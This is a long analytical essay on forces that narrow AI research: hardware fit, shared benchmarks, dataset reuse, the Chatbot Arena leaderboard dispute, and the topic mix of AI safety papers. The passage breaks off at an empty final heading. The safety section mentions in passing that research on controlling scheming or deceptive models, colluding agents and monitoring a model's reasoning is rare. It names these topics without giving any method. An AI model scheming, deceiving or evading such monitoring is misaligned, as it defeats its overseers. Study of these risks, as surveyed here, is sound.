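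Even the late success of neural networks has a rival explanation. *Distributed Training Large-Scale Deep Architectures* (2017) attributes the late success of designs from the 1980s to the scale of both data and computing power, and The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* makes the same point. Researchers in 1989 did not have the millions of labelled images that the web later supplied, and a GPU would not have provided them. An experiment that Hooker cites helps to separate the two causes. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained large, simple neural networks on GPUs and got excellent results on handwritten digits, a small dataset that researchers had used since the 1990s. They enlarged the dataset by distorting its images, but they did not need millions of new ones. Hardware therefore seems to have held neural networks back on that task, though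 it may have mattered less for photographs.

Machine translation is a second case. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers put a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, and most of the field ignored the idea for almost a decade. In 2013 others revived an even older design, from 1997, which encodes a sentence as numbers and decodes it in another language. Once GPUs made such networks practical, they swept the annual translation contests within about two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016.

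The same history also contains the best evidence for the other side. Before neural networks took over, academics spent years building grammar and meaning into translation systems, and these methods often helped when data were scarce. According to Saphra and colleagues, Google tested the promising ones at full scale. Google's old system was still essentially a huge table of phrases when the company retired it. The linguistic methods seem to have lost a fair trial, since Google had ample money and computers and a strong incentive to find something better. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on many such cases to argue that general methods able to exploit more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge.

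Sutton's point weakens the distinction between luck and merit, because the ability to turn cheap computation into good results is a merit of a method. Hooker's definition requires some standard by which the losing idea was better, and which idea counts as better can change with the standard. If a method needs less data but more hours on today's chips, whether it is superior depends on what one expects data and chips to cost in future. I therefore read the hardware lottery as a warning that results on today's machines are a better guide to what works now than to what would work if the machines changed.

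Hardware also changes in response to research ideas. The GPUs that researchers first used were built for video games and had no special circuits for neural networks, while current ones have units for low-precision matrix multiplication. As newer models began to leave many of their numbers at zero, or to run only part of the network for each input, chips and compilers adapted, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025). In 2020 Hooker criticized standard networks for activating every part for every example, unlike the brain, and predicted that chipmakers would learn to exploit zeros. They have done so mostly for zeros in regular patterns, which chips can skip more easily than scattered ones.

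The word "lottery" best fits the first stage, when chips made for games happened to suit neural networks. Nvidia deliberately designed its later chips for its biggest customers. That later stage is ordinary commercial incumbency, which favors ideas that have already succeeded. Saphra and colleagues suggest that researchers can influence it by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. This advice is most practical for researchers with secure funding and a lot of patience.

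### Larger networks since 2020

In 2020 Hooker doubted that networks could keep getting larger for long. She cited image recognition, where nearly doubling a network from 21.8 million to 41.1 million parameters had raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%. Training GPT-3, then the largest language model, had cost an estimated $12 million. She compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon, and noted that the human brain uses about as much energy as an electric shaver. She added that deep networks might still be the way forward.

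Scaling has gone further than Hooker expected. ChatGPT appeared two years after her paper, and the models that followed it are larger and far more capable. But she was right about diminishing returns. Saphra and colleagues report that translation accuracy and language modelling both improve by roughly a fixed amount each time the training data double, so the tenth doubling requires 512 times as much additional data as the first. Hooker questioned whether the rising cost was sustainable, and companies have so far chosen to pay it. The continued progress weakens one reason for thinking that a breakthrough needs a new kind of hardware, but it doesn't show that no better approach exists, because nobody has spent comparable sums on another one.

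Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises Hooker's evidence from two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B, which is about 22 times its size. Dubach adds that Hooker's essay came out as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to GPUs.

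The comparisons are weaker evidence against scaling than they look. In each pair the smaller model is also newer, so it benefits from better data and training methods, and a larger model trained with the same methods might beat both. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model trained on far more text can use a great deal of computing power. The leaderboard does show that the model size needed for a given level of performance falls quickly. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, mentions reports that open models running on modest consumer hardware now approach the usefulness of the best closed models of late 2025 for some programming work, even as the top models continue to scale. This helps small research groups but does little for unusual architectures, because these smaller models are mostly transformers too and run on the same kind of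 chip.

Researchers who work on alternatives still cite the lottery. Yazdanbakhsh, who works on chip design at Google DeepMind, worries that hardware built around transformers could sideline other approaches, such as generating text by diffusion. He also thinks the lottery speeds up progress by concentrating effort on what is workable now. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the lottery changed which ideas could become cheap and convenient enough to dominate, but did not prove that the alternatives were better.

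*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) shows how researchers plan around the hardware lottery. It proposes an architecture called SEAD, in which each unit computes only from its neighbourhood. The paper presents SEAD as a natural fit for future chips that work locally and without a central clock, but trains it as an ordinary convolutional network so that it can use today's GPUs. This is a sensible hedge, but the claim about future chips can't be tested until someone builds them, and anyone whose method loses can say that the right hardware has not been invented. The hardware lottery can justify another look at a failed idea, but it becomes an excuse if nobody specifies which chip would change the result and by how much.

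Hooker and Yazdanbakhsh both want to make it easier to try unusual combinations of algorithms and hardware. She favours long-term public and private funding for hardware without an immediate market, reconfigurable chips, and software that shows how an algorithm performs on several kinds of machine. He suggests chips that give up a little efficiency for flexibility, and he wants academics to publish negative results, which would cost almost nothing. If they also report how much of the chip's speed a failed experiment reached, later researchers can tell whether the idea was bad or the chip didn't suit it.

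### Scarce tools in general

Whoever controls a scarce tool, such as chips, influences which ideas look successful, because researchers need the tool to get results. They can have this influence without holding any opinion about the ideas. The companies that designed graphics chips for games had no view on neural networks, and the engineers who tuned kernels for convolutions were not trying to stop anyone from using capsules.

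Access to a frontier model is a scarce tool in this sense, but the comparison with chips is imperfect because a person decides who gets access. Arguments cannot change a chip's bias, whereas a reviewer can notice that a neglected line of work never gets a trial and make room for it. But a chip rarely rules anything out completely. Researchers could still run capsule networks slowly, on CPUs or on small images, and publish what they found. A researcher who cannot use a closed model at all cannot run even a slow version of the experiment, and leaves no failed result for someone else to re-examine when conditions improve.

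## Shared benchmarks and datasets

A researcher whose idea runs well on the available chips still has to convince other people that the result matters, and in AI they usually do that with a benchmark score. If reviewers, employers and funders all look at the same score, researchers have a reason to choose projects that raise it, so a benchmark can change what people study even if nobody is in charge of the field.

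*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a statement of what to predict, a standard set of examples split into training and evaluation sets, a metric such as accuracy, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, a program learns from the training images and then identifies the digits in images it has not seen. Its score is the percentage it gets right, regardless of how much data or electricity it needed or whether anyone can explain its answers.

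### How AI research came to rely on scores

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use 45 interviews, archives and publication counts to trace the use of shared benchmarks to DARPA, the defence agency that paid for much of early American AI research. DARPA gave large grants with few conditions to laboratories that disagreed about what artificial intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle the question. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and relied partly on how confident or nervous speakers seemed at meetings.

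In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat the only other entry, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. One of the statistical model's developers recalled that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won easily.

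DARPA could impose this system because it had the money, but the practice spread without its help. Conferences started their own competitions, and companies such as Netflix and Yelp paid for others. Over time, according to Koch and Peterson, papers needed a record score to be published at the leading conferences, though a record score did not guarantee publication.

### Why the scores favoured scale

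Benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods for about 25 years. Data were scarce and computers slow, so several families of methods reached similar accuracy, and researchers could choose between them for other reasons. Decision trees were easy to explain, and support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees. Many papers also included a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods work well with little data.

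Tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced learning curves, which show how accuracy changes with the amount of training data. Suppose one method reaches 90% accuracy with a thousand examples and 92% with a million, while another reaches 60% and 97%. A table of results at a million examples ranks the second method higher. A learning curve would also show that the first is better for a hospital with a thousand records.

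In 2012, AlexNet's error rate in the ImageNet contest was more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Other methods could not use graphics chips or huge datasets to the same extent, another example of the hardware lottery. Once larger networks reliably scored higher, a test that counted only accuracy favored whoever could build the largest one. Koch and Peterson add that the safest career choice for researchers was to make small changes to the current record-holding model.

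Researchers searched about 90,000 papers, published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, for keywords of five approaches. Deep learning took off in 2013. Output on older approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed flat while the field grew, so their share fell, as in the four-topic example at the start. People still use these methods widely where deep networks are impractical, so more of the variety survives in practice than at conferences.

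The University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, which describes Koch's research, calls the change from peer review to benchmarking "pivotal" in the field's collapse onto deep learning. The history supports a weaker claim, because benchmarks were in place for a quarter of a century before the field concentrated, so they were not enough by themselves. There is also no comparable field without benchmarks, and researchers who relied on peer review alone might have moved to deep learning after 2012 because it worked. Benchmarks plausibly sped up the shift and gave researchers a reason to drop methods whose strengths the scores did not measure.

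Koch and Peterson credit shared benchmarks with substantial benefits. Two competitions did more to settle the dispute between rule-based and statistical methods than decades of argument. Newcomers could see what they had to do, and funders could see what they had paid for. The field could also agree on an advance within months, without waiting for reviews and citations to build a consensus. AI's most dramatic progress came after researchers let outsiders set their goals, and Koch and Peterson think it came largely because of that. This challenges the view that good science depends on letting researchers choose their own questions.

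### A few datasets from a few institutions

If benchmarks concentrate attention, researchers should be gathering around a small number of datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of which papers use which datasets. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers and 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis.

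For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient of dataset uses, the same measure of inequality that Zhou and colleagues applied to papers across topics. Small samples bias the coefficient, so they multiplied it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets. The median corrected coefficient across all tasks in 2020 was 0.60, the same as for a task with four datasets that account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of uses. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

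The Gini can rise even when research is not concentrating on "fewer and fewer datasets", which is how Koch and colleagues describe the trend. Suppose researchers on a task use four datasets 25 times each, and then also use sixteen new ones once each. The Gini rises from 0 to 0.70, even though the original four's share of uses falls from 100% to 86%. The concentration index falls from 0.25 to 0.19. Some of the measured rise may therefore come from new datasets that few researchers used. Koch and colleagues report that the trend largely holds under other measures, so this is unlikely to explain all of it.

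They also found that many researchers borrow their tests from other tasks. The table gives the median across tasks.

| | All tasks | Computer vision | General methods | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dataset use that relies on datasets made for another task | 57.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 27.4% |
| Share of a task's datasets that its own researchers made | 62.5% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Most research communities build their own datasets but then use ones built by other communities. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation, for example, used a dataset designed for that task. Reviewers find a familiar dataset more persuasive, even when it suits the research question less well.

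Language research was the exception. Its researchers made and used more of their own datasets, and concentration grew more slowly or, in some versions of the analysis, not at all. Yet Khanbayov and Kurban later found the sharpest consolidation of topics in language research, so a field can evidently use varied tests and still converge on one kind of model.

Datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of 43,140 dataset uses. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded only by companies, the American military or the Chinese government. Koch and colleagues suspect that such institutions influence what other researchers study, but say that testing this was beyond the scope of their study. They also see good reasons for some concentration. A benchmark needs many users before anyone can trust it, and large datasets are expensive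 or depend on private records. Sharing them also spares poorer groups the cost of collecting their own data.

Koch and colleagues' data end in June 2021. By then NeurIPS had created a track for dataset and benchmark papers, to reward people for making datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcome the track but doubt that it is enough, since researchers already create datasets that go unused. They would also fund groups at less wealthy institutions to make datasets.

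### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that became the most closely watched ranking of language models after it opened in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site estimates a strength π for each model from these battles, so that

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*. The site converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles.

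Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million head-to-head model comparisons on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected comparisons from the site in early 2025 to identify unreleased models. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found no private versions from academic laboratories. A provider could test many versions and publish the score of only one.

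A provider that can pick the highest-scoring of several versions gains an advantage from luck even if all the versions are equally good. If measurement error has a standard deviation of σ, the best of 10 identical models will score about 1.5σ too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2σ. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which makes σ about 10. The best of 27 copies would then gain about 20 points from luck.

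*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates of how much a developer gains by testing private versions of a model. A summary in the paper puts the gain from 10 versions at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from 20 at about 50. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation behind these figures uses an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It calculates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive.

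Arena's operators are right that gains from luck fade. They say any lasting gain must come from a better model, but "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters. Two different versions of a larger model from Singh and colleagues scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be real, and a company that tests 27 versions can select for whatever these voters like. The voters are not typical of everyone who uses a language model. In one sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

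Companies also receive data from the site, since it sends users' questions to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure how much this data helps, they trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with a different share from the Arena for each. They compared each copy with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and used MMLU, a general knowledge test, as a check.

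| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, not the Arena itself, which is a fair reason to question the size of the effect. But Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with those of human voters, and companies would need little more than that to know which way to adjust their models.

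On other points the two sides differ less than it seems. LMArena says that open models account for 40.9% of the site, not the 8.8% that it attributes to the paper. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, and their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%. LMArena also denies favouring anyone. It says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may test as many models as capacity allows, and that larger companies test more because they develop more models. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some providers knew about private testing. Either way, private testing was formally open to everyone, but the companies that already had the most resources did most of it.

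LMArena has promised to state explicitly that anyone may test several versions of a model, and to mark retired models. If a provider tests more than ten models at once, the released model's score will be provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. LMArena has not agreed to publish every score, which is the main demand in "The Leaderboard Illusion". The programmer Simon Willison wrote that LMArena's first reply skipped the most interesting point, that companies could hide their weaker results.

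Both sides have an interest in the outcome. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its authors, including Sara Hooker, who wrote "The Hardware Lottery", worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. It also explains that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. The abstract presented at NeurIPS 2025 no longer names the companies. The study is about fair competition and does not measure whether the Arena changed what anyone researched, but it helps explain why companies would tune their models to one website.

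### Do scores still decide what gets published?

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that shared benchmarks do narrow research, at least for experimental work, because the field judges contributions mainly by a single number on a well-known test. Diaz-Rodriguez also thinks that reviewers apply a "complexity premium", treating large models and elaborate experiments as signs of depth, which disadvantages small groups. He wants reviewers to ask whether a paper states an idea that an experiment could contradict, and not to reject it mainly because it sets no record.

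He gives no count of rejected papers, and some of the older work he holds up as a model is very well known, so papers built around an idea can succeed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Discontent is growing, but the review deliberately collected critiques, so it can't show how often a score decides whether a paper is accepted. Finding that out would require comparing peer reviews of similar papers with and without record results.

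The best defence of benchmarks is that they let people prove a method that the field dislikes. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on ImageNet, a test that everyone understood, began to change minds. Without such benchmarks, he thinks, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it. BBN's victory in the speech contests was similar. In both cases, good scores won acceptance for a method that experts generally disfavoured and might have kept out if the decision had been theirs.

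These cases are better evidence that benchmarks help unpopular methods than that they help unknown researchers, since BBN was an established research company and AlexNet's team included Geoffrey Hinton, already a leading figure in neural networks. Competing on today's tests can also be expensive. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. A newcomer with a cheap and clever method can still win if the test caps entrants' spending, but few prominent leaderboards do.

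*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book featured by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs online for everyone to use, and this practice worked anyway. The book also accepts the criticism that benchmarks give large technology companies a structural advantage.

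Some critics of the present benchmarking system want a stronger standard. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) proposes a single, constantly updated framework with quality control, and compares it to credit rating agencies and university entrance exams. Such a framework might well stop companies from hiding bad scores. But the whole field would share any blind spots in the test, unless researchers could still publish work that it did not measure.

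## Which questions AI safety research studies

An access body would review proposals to study safety, which is a small but fast-growing part of AI research. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 34 safety papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The measures used for AI research as a whole also work for safety research, but the results depend heavily on what counts as safety, which researchers disagree about.

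### Three topics with 72% of the papers

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at seven conferences on machine learning or language and three on the ethics of AI. A language model sorted the papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. A closely related model then checked the safety and ethics papers, discarded those in which the subject was a side note, and assigned each of the rest one main topic from a fixed list. This left 2,182 safety papers under 19 topics and 4,226 ethics papers under 20.

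Interpretability accounts for 34.9% of the safety papers. Another 19.3% concern red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find out how it fails, and 18.2% concern alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. These three shares are enough to put a floor under the concentration index:

C ≥ 0.349² + 0.193² + 0.182² = 0.192

The inverse is 5.2, so safety research has at most about five effective topics, no matter how the remaining 28% of papers are distributed. The counts for all 19 topics give an index of 0.204, or 4.9 effective topics.

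The maximum effective number of topics for a list of 19 is 19, compared with the five found here, and the index also depends on how the topics are divided. Interpretability counts as one topic, but *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) mentions several quite different kinds, such as circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a network work together, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler features. If interpretability were split into five equal topics, the index would fall to 0.107 and the effective number of topics would rise to 9.4. Also splitting red-teaming and alignment training this way would raise the effective number to about 20.

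Silva and Oduro also sort each list of topics into seven broad groups, so one can calculate the index for safety and for ethics at two levels of detail.

| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Index over the full list of topics | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| Effective number of topics | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Index over seven broad groups | 0.242 | 0.267 |
| Effective number of groups | 4.1 | 3.7 |

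Safety research is clearly more concentrated than ethics research on the full list of topics, but slightly less concentrated when the topics are merged into broad groups. The order changes because the ethics list divides fairness into three topics, which merge into one group with 42% of the papers, while the group that contains interpretability has almost nothing else in it. The claim that safety research is unusually concentrated therefore depends on which list is used.

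### Concentrated, but probably not narrowing

The index covers 2020 to 2025 as a whole, but the evidence suggests that safety research broadened during that period. The interpretability group's share of safety papers fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while the combined share of four kinds of work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. These four kinds make up three of the seven groups. The 2020 figures imply an index of at least 0.36 over the groups. If the 2025 papers were divided among those three groups in the same proportions as in the whole period, the 2025 index was about 0.24.

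The comparison is fragile because it starts from only 34 papers. Still, a sample that small would inflate the index by only about 0.02, too little to explain the difference. Safety research seems to have started out narrow and become somewhat more varied as it grew.

Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and decide, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. The number of agent foundations papers rose from six to about eight, so the field lost share without losing papers, as topics did in the four-topic example.

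Safety papers are more uniform in their methods than in their topics. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit a system. "Automated metrics" is a broad category, and a paper can use several kinds of evidence, so papers in the 93.8% may also use other kinds. But these caveats don't easily explain why the other kinds are so rare, and the methods resemble a research monoculture more than the topics do.

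### Language models and definitions

Language models labelled the 69,290 abstracts, so the figures depend on the accuracy of those labels. Silva and Oduro checked them with a model from a different company. The two models agreed on the broad group for 85% of the papers compared. They agreed less well on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count (Cohen's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the researchers then read the 131 disagreements on which the findings depend and sided with the original model in 96. This is more checking than most studies of this kind report, although it could not catch papers that both models got wrong.

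The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Silva and Oduro took a narrow definition from the safety policies of frontier developers, covering misaligned or misused advanced systems and catastrophic risks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader one that also includes robustness and uncertainty in ordinary systems. They also used a language model to sort papers, mostly from the same conferences, so Silva and Oduro could compare the results paper by paper. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, only 27.3% were safety papers under the narrow definition. Another 31.0% were about reliability, and 32.1% were general machine learning. The two studies agreed on ethics papers 81.1% of the time.

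Under the broader definition, interpretability and red-teaming would almost certainly have smaller shares, because thousands of papers on robustness could enter the total. The count of five effective topics therefore applies to frontier safety as developers define it. That definition is probably the right one for questions about access to frontier models, since developers now control that access, but it also builds their priorities into the count.

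Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names a Black community. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which place most work on social bias under ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of papers focused on race, however classified, and found that only 3 of 254 describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several of the others report that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English, but present this as a problem of ethics.

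Most developers' safety policies have no trigger for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do. A reviewer who took the usual definition of safety literally could reject a study of a discriminatory filter as out of scope, without judging the study's quality.

### The missing work on catastrophic risks

Developers' safety policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. But only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) study how to control untrustworthy models, models that scheme or deceive, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Silva and Oduro conclude that the risks cited publicly to justify the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research.

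The finding holds for the papers counted, but less of this work reaches the main programme of a conference. The sample leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test of dangerous capabilities would most likely appear. Each paper also counts under a single main topic, so a study that examines a model's internals for signs of deception could count only as interpretability, and deception would seem to have attracted no work.

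A sample gathered by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly addresses this objection. It contains 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The papers include a good deal of work on topics that barely appear in conference counts, such as AI systems that improve themselves, groups of AI agents that collude, and attempts to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not calculate how concentrated the sample is, so it shows that work on these topics exists but not how much. The sample also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers often publish informally. Researchers would have to add those posts and company reports before concluding that the whole field, and not just its conferences, neglects a topic.

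### Before and after release

Conference papers come from companies and other institutions alike, so they don't show what companies in particular choose to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, found by searching a public database for terms such as "language model" and adding research from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic.

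OpenAI's o3-mini model identified which of these papers concerned safety and reliability and sorted those into eight categories, although a note to one chart names GPT-4o-mini as the classifier. It selected 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. That is 12% of the stated total of 9,439, but the published totals for universities and companies add up to 8,261. The difference is exactly 1,178, so the larger total may count the safety papers twice, in which case their share was 14%. For most of the analysis, Strauss and colleagues credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, which reduces the sample to 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

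They found that companies increasingly concentrate on two categories, alignment and testing, which deal mostly with models before release. Companies' interest in ethics and bias has waned, and universities now do nearly all of that work. The study's best-known figure is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-stakes uses and risks of AI after release. These percentages come from a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts, and they are shares of all generative AI research, not just safety research. The last column of the table shows how much difference that makes.

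| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share that the classifier counted as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 38% |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 55% |
| Influence on users | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 85% |
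| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 94% |

Most of the papers on finance and medicine are not about safety. For example, a search for "financial" would match a paper about predicting share prices. The searches might also miss relevant papers that mention only doctors and patients, because the search terms Strauss and colleagues list for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician". The percentages are a rough indication of how little attention these subjects get.

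Measured as a share of each group's output, the contrast between companies and universities also varies by topic. Universities do two to three times as much research as companies on medicine and misinformation. The two groups do about the same on influence over users, disclosure and copyright, and companies do twice as much on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. This fits the earlier finding that companies study the failures of their own products, since inaccurate answers are bad for business. Strauss and colleagues also had two language models examine the papers on testing. Only 15 to 35% dealt substantially with systems in use, and the proportion was roughly the same for companies and universities.

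Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts speculative catastrophes ahead of present harms. Commercial incentives cannot explain why universities are almost as inattentive. A better explanation, which Strauss and colleagues also mention, is that companies hold the records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong, while outsiders see only fragments. An academic who wanted to study how chatbots affect lonely users might choose a different subject because the data are out of reach. Companies have the data, but publishing an embarrassing result could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. They may study these subjects privately, which a count of publications would miss.

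### The citation gap

Companies publish fewer safety papers than universities, but their papers are cited far more. Across all generative AI papers in the sample, the companies' 1,527 papers received 119,845 citations, an average of 78, while the universities' 3,578 received 78,858, an average of 22. For safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities. To test whether companies were just working on more popular topics, Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic and found that a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

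The totals depend on a few very famous papers. The sample accidentally omits the citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training its models to follow instructions. Strauss and colleagues put these at 13,000, more than all of MIT's generative AI papers in the sample received. Including them would widen the gap further, but more of the gap would then come from one widely used technique. The sample also counts research that OpenAI and Anthropic posted only on their own websites, while university work had to be in the public database.

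Researchers who cite a safety paper, like those who cite any company paper, have not necessarily taken up its topic. But the most cited safety research is the work on alignment and testing that companies favour, so newcomers who begin with the best-known papers will first encounter the questions companies study.

### Two communities

Roytburg and Miller studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, they selected those with keywords typical of safety or ethics and used a language model to remove false matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They labelled authors by their papers and built a co-authorship network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community.

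The 83.1% figure overstates the separation, because authors get their labels from the papers they write. Two people who have only published together will always have the same label, whatever their interests. Roytburg and Miller tested the result by assigning labels at random, but this breaks the built-in connection between labels and collaborations, so almost any real network would pass the test. The figure can also hardly describe all of the authors' collaborations, since 51% of those in the network had published on both sides.

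The claim that a few authors connect the two communities also needs a baseline. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure is 52.9%. A few prolific authors connect most people in any network of this kind, and the divide between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points.

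Counting steps between authors gives better evidence of a divide. A safety author can be connected to an ethics author within five steps in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random, so the communities are moderately further apart than chance would put them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a much sharper separation in what researchers write. Among their 3,555 papers from the two fields, 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never refer to the other field, and only about 5% engage with it in any depth or combine its concerns with their own. A language model scored the papers for this, and the researchers revised some of their own scores after reading its reasons, which inflated their final agreement with it. Even so, the model's scores would have to be badly wrong for the true share of papers that do neither to be a small majority rather than about 95%.

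Separate communities need not have conflicting aims, as *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out, and the studies of collaboration cannot show whether their aims conflict. Separation may even preserve variety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention the argument that two communities can follow independent lines of inquiry that a forced merger would dilute. But the communities may also solve the same problem twice. For example, both study how to explain a model's decisions and how to learn what people value.

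### Who pays

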